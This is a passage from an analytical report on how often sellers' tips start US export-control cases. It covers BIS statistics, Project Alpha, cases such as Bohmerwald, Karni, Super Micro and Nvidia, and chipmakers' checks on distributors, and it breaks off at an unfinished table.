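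On balance, the need for secrecy justifies withholding the details of a live case, but not the lack of any public account of what happens to tips. BIS could publish how many tips it receives from sellers each year, how many an agent follows up and how many contribute to an enforcement action. Yearly totals would not identify a buyer or an informant, and they would give companies some reason to think reporting is worth the trouble.

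### Project Alpha and the case for an intermediary

In 2011, the British government tried a different approach by funding Project Alpha at King's College London to help companies resist illicit buyers. Wyn Bowen, who led the project, dates its start to the spring in *The Private Sector as a Non-Proliferation Asset*, while Daniel Salisbury, a researcher on the project, dates it to the summer in an Arms Control Association article. Ian Stewart, whose work on "antiproliferation" appeared earlier, ran the project day to day.

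Over its first two years, the team worked with more than 300 firms and trade bodies in Britain and abroad. It collected data on suspicious enquiries the firms received, wrote guidance and ran training seminars for the industries most at risk. Some of its workshops covered the nuclear, carbon fibre and electronics industries in Britain. Others took place in the Chinese cities of Dalian and Qingdao, because small Chinese distributors often acted as intermediaries between Western manufacturers and buyers in Iran or North Korea.

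The project concentrated on products that few companies sell and that a weapons programme would struggle to make itself, including vacuum components and special alloys. The makers are often small firms with little money for compliance. In a 2009 British government survey of more than 500 exporters, 82 per cent said compliance cost between 1 and 10 per cent of revenue, and 12 per cent said it cost more. Salisbury therefore wanted the large aerospace and defence companies that buy from these firms to make good export checks a condition of doing business.

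Companies that joined a scheme called Partners Against Proliferation pledged to follow its guidelines, encourage their suppliers to do the same and share suspicious enquiries with the project team. The guidelines also asked them to collect and vet enquiries about sensitive products and to do their best to tell the security agencies about illicit attempts to buy. The British government submitted the guidelines to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published them as an example of best practice.

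The team also studied what had happened to particular companies. Others could learn from these cases only if the companies involved were willing to discuss them despite the embarrassment. MKS Instruments, an American manufacturer, found that its pressure gauges had reached Iran's centrifuge programme. It had licences to ship them to a Chinese distributor, but the end-user undertaking was false. Bowen reports that MKS then redesigned its supply chain to prevent a repeat.

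Salisbury argued that a neutral third party should collect enquiries and remove anything that could identify the company that reported them. It could then pass on the buyer's name, the product and the method. This would ease the fear of prosecution that keeps some firms silent, and it would prevent competitors from learning about those firms' customers. The third party could also speak more freely than a government. At the time, the only list of suspect parties that Britain gave its exporters covered Iran, and officials were reluctant for diplomatic reasons to name other countries through which goods might pass.

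Removing the seller's name has a drawback that Salisbury does not address. Investigators need to know which company to call if they want the original e-mails or want an undercover agent to take the salesperson's place. Removing the name may also fail to hide the seller when only a few firms make the product, since a description of the pump could identify its manufacturer. An intermediary could deal with the first problem by keeping the name and asking the company's permission before investigators make contact. Dealing with the second would require a vaguer description, which would be less useful to the other manufacturers.

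Project Alpha showed that an intermediary could attract companies. Salisbury concluded that firms are often keen to share information if they can do so cheaply and in confidence, though he was assessing his own project. The count of 300 firms measures the project's reach, but neither Salisbury nor Bowen says how many enquiries the firms handed over or whether any led to a seizure or an arrest.

The Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, later held a competition to design an American system for sharing refused enquiries. It asked for a platform, run by a trusted industry association, where companies would submit suspicious enquiries and could check new customers against the anonymised results. Trainer and Finlay, who wrote up the entries, wanted built-in incentives for companies that otherwise had no reason to report.

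Several entries did not solve that problem. Proposals to reward whistleblowers through a blockchain, a shared tamper-resistant database, mostly concerned orders that had gone through or that the government had already seen. Automatically matching names against known bad actors would miss new companies. A more promising design would record every incoming order so that a company could not choose what to leave out, but firms would have to hand over far more commercial information.

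Another entry would have scored buyers by the share of their attempted purchases that sellers completed. The score could expose a front company that tries one manufacturer after another, but it could also penalize an honest new firm, because each cautious refusal would lower the firm's score and make the next refusal more likely. Trainer and Finlay judged that no single design would be enough, though a combination might work.

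The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, has also sought this kind of information. Georgia Tech's *Matti Tarvainen* page lists an event on the agency's outreach programme to collect trade data relevant to its inspections. The listing doesn't give the programme's dates, results or number of participating states or firms, so it is not evidence that the programme worked. Such data could still be useful. A buyer who approaches pump makers in Germany, Japan and the United States may seem a minor concern to each government, but an inspector who sees all three enquiries could compare them with what the buyer's country has declared.

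## How often sellers' tips have started major cases

Sellers' tips have started export prosecutions, but neither BIS nor anyone else appears to publish how often. In the 28 case summaries from 2003 and 2023 counted below, one case clearly began with a seller's tip, and 23 summaries omit the case's origin, so tips could have started anywhere from 4 to 86 per cent of these cases. The cases most clearly started by sellers involved fairly small sums, although money is a poor measure of how dangerous a missile part or a nuclear trigger is.

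This section classifies each case by its first recorded lead, since several people may notice the same buyer. The first recorded lead is the earliest event in the published account that brought the buyer or the shipment to the authorities' attention. It may come from a seller, a bank, customs officers, an informant, a business rival, an intelligence agency or a company disclosing its own violation. If the account gives no such event, the case counts as unknown even if a seller later helped investigators, because companies often cooperate with investigations they did not start.

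### Cases that a seller started

David Bohmerwald owned Components Cooper, an electronics resale business in Raleigh, North Carolina. According to the Justice Department's *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Illegally Export Sensitive Technology*, he bought 100 accelerometers from an American electronics company. The sensors have many civilian uses but can also help improve missiles' flight and measure what munitions do to structures. Exporting them to China required a licence.

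Bohmerwald told the supplier that the accelerometers were for an end user in Missouri. The supplier found the request suspicious and notified law enforcement. When federal agents contacted the Missouri company, it said it had no pending order with him. Checking government lists would probably not have stopped the sale, because the buyer and the stated end user were both American firms.

After the accelerometers arrived, Bohmerwald left two parcels at a FedEx shop, one addressed to a business in China. A BIS agent detained that parcel and found all 100 accelerometers inside. Bohmerwald had declared their value as $100, though they were worth nearly $20,000. He admitted he was buying for a Chinese company and pleaded guilty. He faced up to 20 years in prison, but according to BIS he was sentenced to two years' probation and a $10,000 forfeiture.

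The tip mattered because the government had little other chance of noticing the sale. A sale from one American firm to another produces no export papers. The false value would also have helped hide the export itself. The BIS agent Fox (2025) explains in *Criminal Complaint* that exporters must file electronic export information for goods worth $2,500 or more and for any goods that need a licence. A parcel valued at $100, with no licence, would not have appeared to need a filing.

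A Massachusetts manufacturer started an earlier case, but only after its product had reached Iran, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Don't Let This Happen to You!!!* (2003), a collection of enforcement cases. In April 1998 Jabal Damavand General Trading, a Dubai company, bought a $435,000 ferrology analysis system. Before shipping it, the manufacturer obtained written statements that Jabal would use it in Dubai. An employee who tested the system after delivery thought Jabal's representatives were behaving suspiciously and told his managers. They asked Jabal to confirm the end user and destination, and Jabal repeated its assurance.

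Soon afterward, an Indian firm faxed the manufacturer asking for spare parts for the same system, which was now in Iran. The manufacturer reported this to the Commerce Department's export enforcement office in Boston. The investigation ended with a ten-year denial of Jabal's export privileges.

The manufacturer had asked Jabal twice and received false answers both times. The observations of the manufacturer's employee and the request for parts were much better evidence, because Jabal controlled neither. If the manufacturer had called the authorities when the employee first raised his doubts, they might have found the instrument still in Dubai.

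Nuclear suppliers have also provided first leads. Pfeiffer Vacuum told agents about a suspicious Canadian customer when they visited the company in February 2009. This counts as a seller's lead, though Pfeiffer might never have reported the order if the agents had not come.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Illicit Trade*, a catalogue of nearly 50 case studies on smuggling, lists two more candidates, both from January 2009. In one, a company detected large Iranian valve orders by scrutinising the items and end users instead of relying on lists. In the other, a company and government authorities together disrupted an Iranian procurement scheme. Neither title mentions a prosecution. A good tip may end without one, particularly when the buyer is in Iran and beyond the reach of a court.

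### When the seller's report came second

Tao Jiang's case is harder to classify because customs officers and the manufacturer each raised an alarm. Export Compliance Daily's *Part 1*, a round-up of enforcement actions from early 2023, describes how Jiang and his company, Broad Tech System, ordered photoresist and developer from a manufacturer in Rhode Island. Chipmakers use these chemicals to print circuit patterns on silicon. The order was intended for a state-owned company in Nanjing that develops chips for Chinese air defence and early warning systems.

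In 2018, US Customs and Border Protection told the Commerce Department about an intended shipment of 58 gallons of photoresist to the Nanjing company. The chemicals went back to the manufacturer. Jiang then asked the manufacturer to make 94 gallons for a different Chinese company, which it found suspicious and reported to the Commerce Department.

Investigators discovered that Jiang and Broad Tech had tried to hide the real end user and that the Nanjing company had wired $65,000 for the original 58 gallons. Jiang and Broad Tech pleaded guilty in January 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe what appears to be the same case, in which the company was fined $120,000 and its owner $5,500, and each received a year's probation.

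Under the first-lead rule, this is a customs case, which understates the manufacturer's contribution. The second order named a new recipient, so an officer who checked only names might not have connected it to the first, but the manufacturer knew that the same man was ordering the same chemical. However, the manufacturer had an unusually good reason for suspicion because 58 gallons had just been returned to it, and it might have noticed nothing without the customs referral.

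Some accounts credit another manufacturer, PerkinElmer, with raising the alarm about Asher Karni, a businessman in Cape Town who bought American equipment for customers in Pakistan and India. The Justice Department's *South African resident sentenced for trafficking in nuclear detonators and other commodities* (2005) gives a different sequence of events.

The equipment included triggered spark gaps, which are high-speed electrical switches. Hospitals use them in machines that break up kidney stones, but they can also detonate nuclear weapons. In June 2003 Humayun Khan, who ran a company in Islamabad, asked Karni to buy some for a Pakistani customer. Karni approached PerkinElmer's French sales representative, who quoted a price but warned that the switches needed a US export licence and that Karni would have to certify that they would stay in South Africa and have no nuclear use. Karni declined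 at first, but Khan pressed him to find another source. Karni then turned to a broker in New Jersey, who began ordering 200 of the switches from inside the United States.

In July an anonymous source told Commerce Department and customs agents about the plan. The agents approached PerkinElmer only after this tip, and the company agreed to cooperate and to disable the switches before the broker received them. In October the agents tracked the first 66 switches from the United States to South Africa, and from there through the United Arab Emirates to Pakistan. They arrested Karni when he landed in Denver on 1 January 2004. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison, below the guideline range of 87 to 108 months, because he had helped the government.

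PerkinElmer's help was valuable because it let the agents follow the shipment to Pakistan without supplying working triggers. But the agents already knew about the order when they contacted the company. The French representative had asked sensible questions a month earlier, and the Justice Department does not mention any report of that enquiry.

The tip may have come from a business rival. Mother Jones' *The Middleman* reports that somebody was intercepting Karni's e-mails and passing the details to the Commerce Department. His former employer, Eagle Technology, had fired him for competing with it and stood to gain from his arrest. Eagle's lawyer told the magazine he would like to think the company was the source, but the magazine could not identify the source. Seema Gahlaut, an export-control researcher, estimated a fifty-fifty chance that Karni's deals would have stayed hidden without the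 tip. The case therefore counts as one started by an informant.

A company's information also helped an existing investigation in the 2025 case of Benlin Yuan, whom US authorities accuse of conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips to China. According to Fox's affidavit, a representative of a US logistics firm told agents on 10 May that 14 pallets were in its New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. The representative gave the agents photographs of what appeared to be Nvidia circuit boards from earlier shipments.

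Two days later an undercover agent watched workers at the warehouse cover Nvidia labels with labels for a brand that apparently did not exist. Agents detained equipment worth about $30 million, roughly 1,500 times the value of Bohmerwald's parcel. The logistics firm's information led agents to the pallets, but according to Fox, they were already investigating the scheme when they received it, so the first lead is unknown. The firm was also carrying the goods, not selling them.

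### Disclosures and unknown beginnings

A company's report can also start a case against one of its own employees. Jonathan Soong worked for the Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit that licensed US Army flight-control software under a contract with NASA. His duties included screening customers for export compliance. Soong sold software to Beihang University in Beijing, which he knew was on the Entity List. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of Company That Self-Disclosed Export Control Offenses* says the association reported the offences itself. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the association, and Soong was sentenced to 20 months in prison.

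This counts as a self-disclosure, although the case may have started with a customer, whose questions reportedly led the association to look at the sales. The announcement by NASA's inspector general does not mention those questions, so a coder working from it alone would miss the customer's role.

A customer's role is clearer in the case of 3D Systems, which makes 3D printers and prints parts for other companies. Its subsidiary Quickparts had sent controlled design documents to China. A customer told Quickparts that it had violated export rules. The customer also submitted a disclosure to BIS, so the tip came from a buyer rather than a supplier. 3D Systems eventually settled with three government departments for a total of more than $25 million, Export Compliance Daily reports.

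MKS Instruments, whose pressure gauges reached Iran's centrifuge programme, helped investigators in one case, but it is unclear what started the investigation. In May 2012 US authorities arrested Qiang Hu, a sales manager at its Shanghai subsidiary, during a visit to the parent company in Massachusetts. The Justice Department alleged that Hu and others had shipped gauges under licences issued to genuine MKS customers and then delivered them to somebody else, and that they had also obtained licences in the name of a front company. The Associated Press' *Employee Charged With Illegal Exports To China* put the value of the exports at $6.5 million and quoted MKS as saying it was cooperating.

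The published accounts do not appear to explain how the investigation began. MKS may have reported Hu, or agents may have traced a gauge back to one of the licences. The company cooperated and was not a target, which is consistent with either. The buyers themselves might not have looked suspicious. The Export Law Blog's *PRC Citizen Arrested For Manometer Exports* (2012) notes that, with one exception, the affidavit did not claim that the real end users would have been refused licences. Hu's e-mails suggested that he found licensing too slow and expensive for small orders.

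In other cases, the published account starts after the investigation did. BIS charged Kenneth Scott, a radio dealer in Montana, over an attempt to supply radios to Iran. The violations began in 2017, when an undercover FBI agent asked Scott for a price, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Charges Business Owner With Export Violations* (2022). The first lead was presumably whatever prompted the FBI to approach Scott.

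| Case | First recorded lead | What the seller or handler did |
|---|---|---|
| Bohmerwald, accelerometers | Seller | Reported an odd order |
| Jabal Damavand, analysis system | Seller | Reported a request for spare parts |
| Pfeiffer Vacuum's Canadian customer | Seller | Told visiting agents about the order |
| Jiang and Broad Tech, photoresist | Customs | Reported the second order |
| Karni, spark gaps | Informant, possibly a rival | Disabled the goods at the agents' request |
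| Universities Space Research Association, software | Self-disclosure | Reported its own employee |
| 3D Systems, design documents | A customer's disclosure | Committed the violation |
| Hu, MKS pressure gauges | Unknown | Cooperated |
| Scott, radios | Unknown | Committed the violation |
| Yuan, Nvidia chips | Unknown | The logistics firm supplied details and photographs |

These cases are a selection, so the proportions in the table can't be generalized to other cases. As far as published accounts show, none of them began with a bank or an intelligence agency.

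### What the official figures count

BIS counted 65 convictions, 53 completed administrative enforcement actions and 455 warning letters for fiscal year 2025. These totals can't be used to calculate how often sellers' tips started cases, because BIS's annual report does not say how any of the cases began. It describes Bohmerwald's case as "Accelerometers to Hong Kong" and does not mention the supplier who reported him. The absence of a tip from the report's description of a case is therefore not evidence that no seller came forward.

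The convictions would be a poor denominator even if BIS reported how each case began. BIS lists 63 of the 65, leaving out two that courts sealed. Of the 63, 28 involve firearms, ammunition or gun parts, and another seven involve stolen government property, where there was no seller who could have become suspicious.

By a rough count, only 17 of the 63 defendants dealt in commercial goods, such as aircraft parts, electronics and chemicals, that a wary supplier might have refused to sell them. BIS also counts defendants rather than cases, and five of the seven convictions for stolen property appear to come from a single theft ring.

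The 53 administrative actions offer no better evidence of how often sellers' tips start major cases. Twenty-nine were export bans that followed earlier criminal convictions. Another 13 were temporary orders, mostly against Russian airlines. The remaining 11 were settlements, nearly all with companies that had broken the rules on their own exports.

BIS lists routine review of export documents, overseas end-use checks and information from industry among the sources of its investigations, but it does not give the share that comes from each. Congressional testimony and academic datasets of prosecutions do not appear to give those shares either.

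BIS opened 290 cases about exports to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). Over the same period, BIS officers carried out 676 end-use checks, mainly concerning those countries, and rated 38 of them unfavourable. BIS staff are supposed to create an investigative lead for each unfavourable check, so these checks could have started roughly 38 of the cases at most.

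If each of those leads opened a separate case, they would account for about 13 per cent of the 290. The real share was probably lower, because the auditors found that staff did not always create the leads. Some of the 94 checks that officers could not complete may also have opened cases, but most of the 290 must have started in another way, and sellers could have reported many or very few of those.

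Only seven of the 290 cases in the audit had closed, and the auditors say a case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close. A case that ended in 2025 probably began around 2020 or 2021, so dividing one year's convictions by the same year's tips would not give a reliable conversion rate. BIS would have to follow each year's tips until the resulting cases closed.

### A count of 28 case summaries

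A rough count is possible from published summaries of the first 18 cases in BIS's February 2003 collection and the first ten in Export Compliance Daily's round-up of early 2023. Each case is classified by the first lead in its summary, without using other sources.

| First recorded lead | BIS collection, 2003 | Trade press, 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Customs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
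| End-use check | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-disclosure, in part | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A customer's disclosure | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bank, rival, informant or intelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not stated | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| All cases | 18 | 10 | 28 |

The case that came from a seller is Jabal Damavand, and the one that came from customs is Jiang. The end-use check was for an infrared camera in Israel, and Eli Cohen hid the camera's location from agents. Kaiser Aluminum made the partial self-disclosure. It told the government about its unlicensed exports of potassium fluoride, a chemical-weapon precursor, but not about its exports of high-strength aluminium rod, which can be used in uranium enrichment.

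The origin of the case is missing from 82 per cent of the summaries. Sometimes the wording is circular. In a case about pipe-coating materials for Libya, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it learned of the shipments through a joint investigation, without explaining what had prompted it.

If *s* is the number of summaries that put a seller first, *u* the number with no stated origin and *n* the total, then the seller's share lies between

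*s*/*n* and (*s* + *u*)/*n*.

Sellers' tips started between 1 and 24 of the 28 cases, or 4 to 86 per cent. The range is wide because the origin of 23 cases is unknown. Sellers started one of the five explained cases, but applying that share to all 28 would assume that they started the unexplained cases equally often, and there is no evidence for that. Five cases are also too few for a reliable percentage.

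Sellers' tips look somewhat more important when the sample is limited to cases a seller could have reported. In most of the 28 cases, the accused was the exporter itself or one of its employees. In nine, the accused was a buyer, re-exporter or middleman who had obtained the goods from somebody else. A seller's tip started one of those nine and followed an earlier lead in another, while six have no stated origin. Sellers therefore contributed to at least two of the nine, a better record than one in 28 suggests, though the sample is tiny.

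Public records sometimes show how an unexplained case began. Soong's case is one of the eight unexplained cases from 2023, but the self-disclosure appears in the NASA announcement. Checking court files and press releases for all 23 could probably narrow the range.

Adding later BIS collections would also help, but the editions overlap, so anyone pooling them would first have to remove the duplicates. Hu's case, for example, is in both BIS's collection from around 2015 and Bureau of Industry and Security (2019).

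### How publicity distorts the count

BIS chooses which cases go into its collections. *BIS Releases New Edition of "Don't Let This Happen to You!"* (2024) describes the publication as a set of case examples highlighting the agency's enforcement efforts. The publication's title addresses exporters, and a case about an exporter that broke the rules is a more natural warning to them than one about an exporter that gave the agency a tip. This selection probably makes seller tips look rarer than they are.

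Press releases may have the opposite effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants companies to report suspicious buyers, so it has a reason to publicise the tips that worked. In the 2015 collection, David Mills, then head of export enforcement at BIS, told exporters, "You are our eyes and ears". When officials announced Karni's sentence, a Commerce Department official praised the department's partnership with industry. A reader who saw only that remark could easily conclude that industry had started the case.

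Investigators also conceal their sources because they may need to protect an informant, an intelligence method or a company that fears losing customers. The Justice Department did not name the electronics company that reported Bohmerwald, and in a smaller market it might have left out the tip. This secrecy hides tips from sellers and other sources alike, so it widens the range of possible values for the sellers' share without indicating whether the true share is near the high or low end. It could easily explain why intelligence agencies are absent from the count.

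Another reason self-disclosures are scarce in case collections is that few end in penalties. Mills wrote that, over several years, only about 3 per cent of self-disclosures had ended in a civil penalty. Most led to warning letters, which BIS does not normally write up as cases. Self-disclosures may therefore generate much of BIS's work but few of its published cases.

BIS could remove much of this uncertainty by recording the first lead whenever it opens a case and publishing yearly totals for each type of lead. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General says that BIS originally designed its case management system to track investigative leads and cases, so the system may already hold some of this information. BIS would also need to record later contributions separately, because a case like Jiang's would otherwise be credited only to customs.

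### Small cases and orders that never shipped

None of the cases that clearly began with a seller's tip was large compared with other recent enforcement cases. The accelerometers cost nearly $20,000 and the ferrology system $435,000. By comparison, Cadence's illegal sales came to $45.3 million, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted.

Part of the difference comes from whom the government can punish. The largest recent BIS penalties fell on Cadence and Applied Materials, which were the sellers. A company that knowingly breaks the rules will not report its own sale. An honest seller's tip is more likely to concern a foreign front company or a small reseller, which is unlikely to produce a nine-figure fine. Ranking cases by penalty therefore almost guarantees that supplier tips will seem unimportant.

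The value of the goods can also be a poor measure of a tip's importance. Karni's 200 spark gaps would have fitted in a few boxes, but they could have been used as detonators for nuclear weapons. If the French sales representative had reported Karni's enquiry in June 2003 and the authorities had acted on it, the tip would have contributed greatly to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

It might also not have appeared in the figures. If PerkinElmer had refused the order, the authorities had warned every other supplier of spark gaps, and Karni had given up, there would have been no shipment to follow to Pakistan. Prosecutors would have had much less evidence against him, and might have had no case to bring. Similarly, a pump maker's tip that stops a front company at the first e-mail adds nothing to BIS's counts of convictions, detentions or seizures.

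## Why suspicious orders go unnoticed or unreported

Sellers miss suspicious orders when a distributor or broker stands between them and the real buyer, or when the product is so common that the order doesn't stand out. They may not report the orders they do notice because they could lose the sale, or because a report could lead investigators to their own past sales. Sometimes people inside the company help the buyer. Public evidence is good on the role of distributors but poor on fear of prosecution, because companies rarely publish their reasons for not reporting a suspicion.

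### Buyers behind distributors

A pump maker that sells through a distributor may never learn that the final buyer is a coffee company. Asher Karni took advantage of a similar arrangement when he ordered spark gaps through a broker in New Jersey.

The most detailed evidence comes from the chip industry. For *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent a year examining AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, whose chips kept turning up in Russian weapons. Each company told the staff that its direct customers were not the main source of the diversion, which implies that later buyers were. Yet none of the four audited every distributor's export controls each year, and Texas Instruments and Intel did no routine export audits of distributors.

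In July 2023, somebody emailed a senior investigator at Texas Instruments about chips going to Russia. The email named the types of part and the companies they were meant for, and included photographs of the boxes. The suspect customer bought from Texas Instruments' largest distributor. Texas Instruments and the distributor both investigated and blocked the customer. Texas Instruments also had a contractual right to audit the distributor but did not use it, so it lost a chance to find out whether the distributor had other customers like that one.

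The companies could have found some of these buyers sooner. In early 2024 BIS gave all four companies customs data to compare with their sales records, and each found firms that might be diverting chips to Russia. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, had published a report based on similar data in June 2023. Its representative testified that financial institutions asked how to get such data, but no chipmaker did. AMD later ran a wider search with commercial software, found 11 more suspect firms and reported them to BIS. These tips did come from a supplier, but AMD ran the search only after BIS had asked it to check the customs data.

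### Common goods and small orders

Between January and October 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of the goods it most wanted for weapons, in more than 800,000 transactions. The average transaction was about $11,000, and a salesperson would see little unusual in an order of that size for ordinary chips.

Totals can reveal what single orders don't. The four companies together shipped over 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021, nearly 12 times as many to Armenia and 2.4 times as many to Turkey. A manager who compared countries would have seen the change, at least at a company that took part in it. (The subcommittee added the four companies' figures together and warned that the increases might not apply to each one.)

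But a company that watched only for surges would have missed the main route. Shipments to China and Hong Kong fell over the same period, although researchers believe firms there supplied most of the chips that still reached Russia. Sales to both were already so large that the diverted chips did not stand out.

Online sales make it even harder to notice a bad buyer. BIS once asked Texas Instruments who would use the chips that a suspected diverter had bought on its website. The company could supply only a box the buyer had ticked to confirm that the chips were not for a military user. It did not appear to require online buyers to name the end user.

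### What checking costs

Compliance costs are heaviest for small firms, which have to learn the same rules as large ones with fewer people. Salisbury's Arms Control Association article cites the usual evidence, a 2009 British survey in which 82 per cent of firms put the burden at 1 to 10 per cent of revenue.

These are the firms' own estimates, and it is unclear what they cover. Salisbury introduces them with "saw this as", after a list that includes lost business as well as staff training and screening software, so the figures may include forgone sales as well as spending. The main band is also too wide to give a useful average, running from £50,000 to £500,000 for a firm with revenue of £5 million. The survey is reasonable evidence that exporters found compliance burdensome, but it does not measure the cost of following up or reporting a single doubtful enquiry.

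Cost is a poor excuse for the four chipmakers, which are among the largest in the United States. An AMD audit official told the subcommittee's staff that distributor audits were "not difficult". BIS reviews companies' export compliance plans for free, but in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 it reviewed only four from semiconductor-related companies, and none of the four chipmakers requested a review. AMD said it had not audited its own compliance department since the invasion of Ukraine because it had not identified any specific problem, although audits are one of the main ways to identify problems.

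### Lost sales and past sales

Refusing a doubtful order costs the seller money immediately, while most of the benefit goes to other people. A team that Analog Devices set up to look for suspicious resale blocked $66 million of sales in fiscal year 2023. The company also stopped selling to brokers and resellers. Salespeople on commission, including some at Cadence, have a personal reason to resist such a policy.

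Past sales give a company a different reason not to report a suspicious order. If the pump maker sold the coffee company ten pumps last year and only now has doubts, reporting the new order may lead investigators to ask about the old one. Salisbury based his warning about fear of prosecution on his experience with exporters and did not measure how common the fear was.

The chipmakers' responses to questions about past sales are consistent with this fear but do not prove it. Conflict Armament Research, which examines captured weapons, asks manufacturers where particular components went. Texas Instruments received more than 100 requests from August 2022 onwards. It began substantive work on them only in February 2024, after the subcommittee had announced a hearing with a witness from the organisation. Analog Devices had not engaged with any of its 20 requests by March 2024. It later said it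 had contacted Conflict Armament Research that July, after learning that the US government trusted the organisation. Intel took between one and 14 months to reply, and once answered a question about distributors by referring to the public list on its website. AMD took three or four months but gave shipping dates, distributors and intended users where it had them.

Private lawsuits have since added to the risk. Techzine's *Intel and AMD sued for chips in Russian missiles* reports that dozens of Ukrainians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas over five attacks between 2023 and 2025, accusing them of "willful ignorance". *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation Against TI, Tech Firms* (Curriden, 2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed claims by five victims in July 2026 because they had not shown that the companies' conduct caused the injuries.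 The judge also ruled that federal law does not preempt such claims, so a later plaintiff with better evidence of causation might succeed. A company's own records of a suspicious customer could supply that evidence.

### What has changed since the Senate report

The chipmakers had begun to tighten their checks by the time the Senate report appeared in September 2024. Analog Devices planned to audit every distributor's export controls annually from fiscal year 2025. AMD planned a special audit of how its distributors check their own customers, and Intel was reviewing new policies. These plans don't show whether fewer chips reached Russia.

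In its second report, in December 2024, the subcommittee called the Commerce Department's enforcement "inadequate". In a letter that week, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, cited news reports that the Russian military was still getting Texas Instruments parts through front companies in Hong Kong (Fortune, 2024).

Enforcement has become harsher since then. BIS counts about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties from its cases in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, though the Cadence case accounted for much of the increase. Indictments rose from 112 to 162. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued new rules for sellers of AI chips.

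### The Super Micro case

A company's checks are much weaker if a senior insider is working for the buyer. In March 2026, US prosecutors accused Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw of doing this at Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. The other defendants are Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

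According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of "Company-1", a Southeast Asian company, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped the servers to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly produced false records to get the orders past Super Micro's internal approval.

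Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department specifically says that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance team did inspect the customer. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for such checks by filling storage sites with thousands of nonworking replica servers. Super Micro audited one rented warehouse in August 2025. Some of the same replicas were later in place for a Commerce Department inspector. Beforehand, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

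The table sets out who could have noticed what, if the allegations are true.

| Who | What they could see | What they may not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw and Chang | That the real customers were in China | Nothing important, since they allegedly ran the scheme |
| Super Micro's compliance team | Very large orders, and servers sitting in storage | That the end-user records were false and the servers were dummies |
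| The logistics firm | Servers going into unmarked boxes for China | That Company-1 had claimed to be the end user |
| The Commerce Department inspector | Labelled servers in a warehouse | That somebody had just moved the labels |

The fact that the servers were in storage should have prompted questions. AI servers are expensive and soon outdated, so a company that has bought thousands of them normally wants to run them. A delayed data centre or something similar could be an innocent explanation, but an auditor could have asked to see the building site. Counting boxes and reading labels checked only what the defendants had prepared, while switching on a few machines chosen at random would have exposed the dummies.

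Only the case against Sun has been decided. He pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea does not prove that either of them is guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme and that it was working with investigators.

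### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia is one step further from the end user than Super Micro, because other companies build its chips into servers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that the chips had been smuggled to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls.

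Both of his statements can be true, because Nvidia can lawfully sell chips that someone else later smuggles, provided it did not have "knowledge" of the diversion, which the EAR defines broadly. The senators therefore have to establish what warnings Nvidia had and when.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, blocked some of the company's attempts to inspect shipments, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating, and Huang testified that Nvidia was too, but had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. A customer may have honest reasons to keep visitors out of a data centre, but a blocked inspection is still a red flag. Nvidia would have had to resolve it before shipping more chips, and a lack of proof of smuggling is not enough to do that.

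The senators also questioned Huang about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He denied sharing sensitive company information with her. Even if nothing improper happened, employees may hesitate to challenge a customer with personal ties to their chief executive, so someone independent of him should review that account.

### Where refused buyers go

A persistent buyer needs only one careless seller. In the earlier invented example, each pump maker stopped 72 per cent of illicit orders, and a buyer who approached five of them had an 81 per cent chance of getting the pumps. If one of the five stopped only 10 per cent, that chance would rise to about 97 per cent, because the buyer fails only if all five refuse (1 − (0.72⁴ × 0.10)).

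The table shows which measures would help. Where makers share refusals, every maker in the scheme is assumed to recognise and turn away a buyer whom another has refused. The buyer picks the first maker at random and tries all five if necessary.

| Arrangement | Chance that the buyer gets the pumps |
|---|---|
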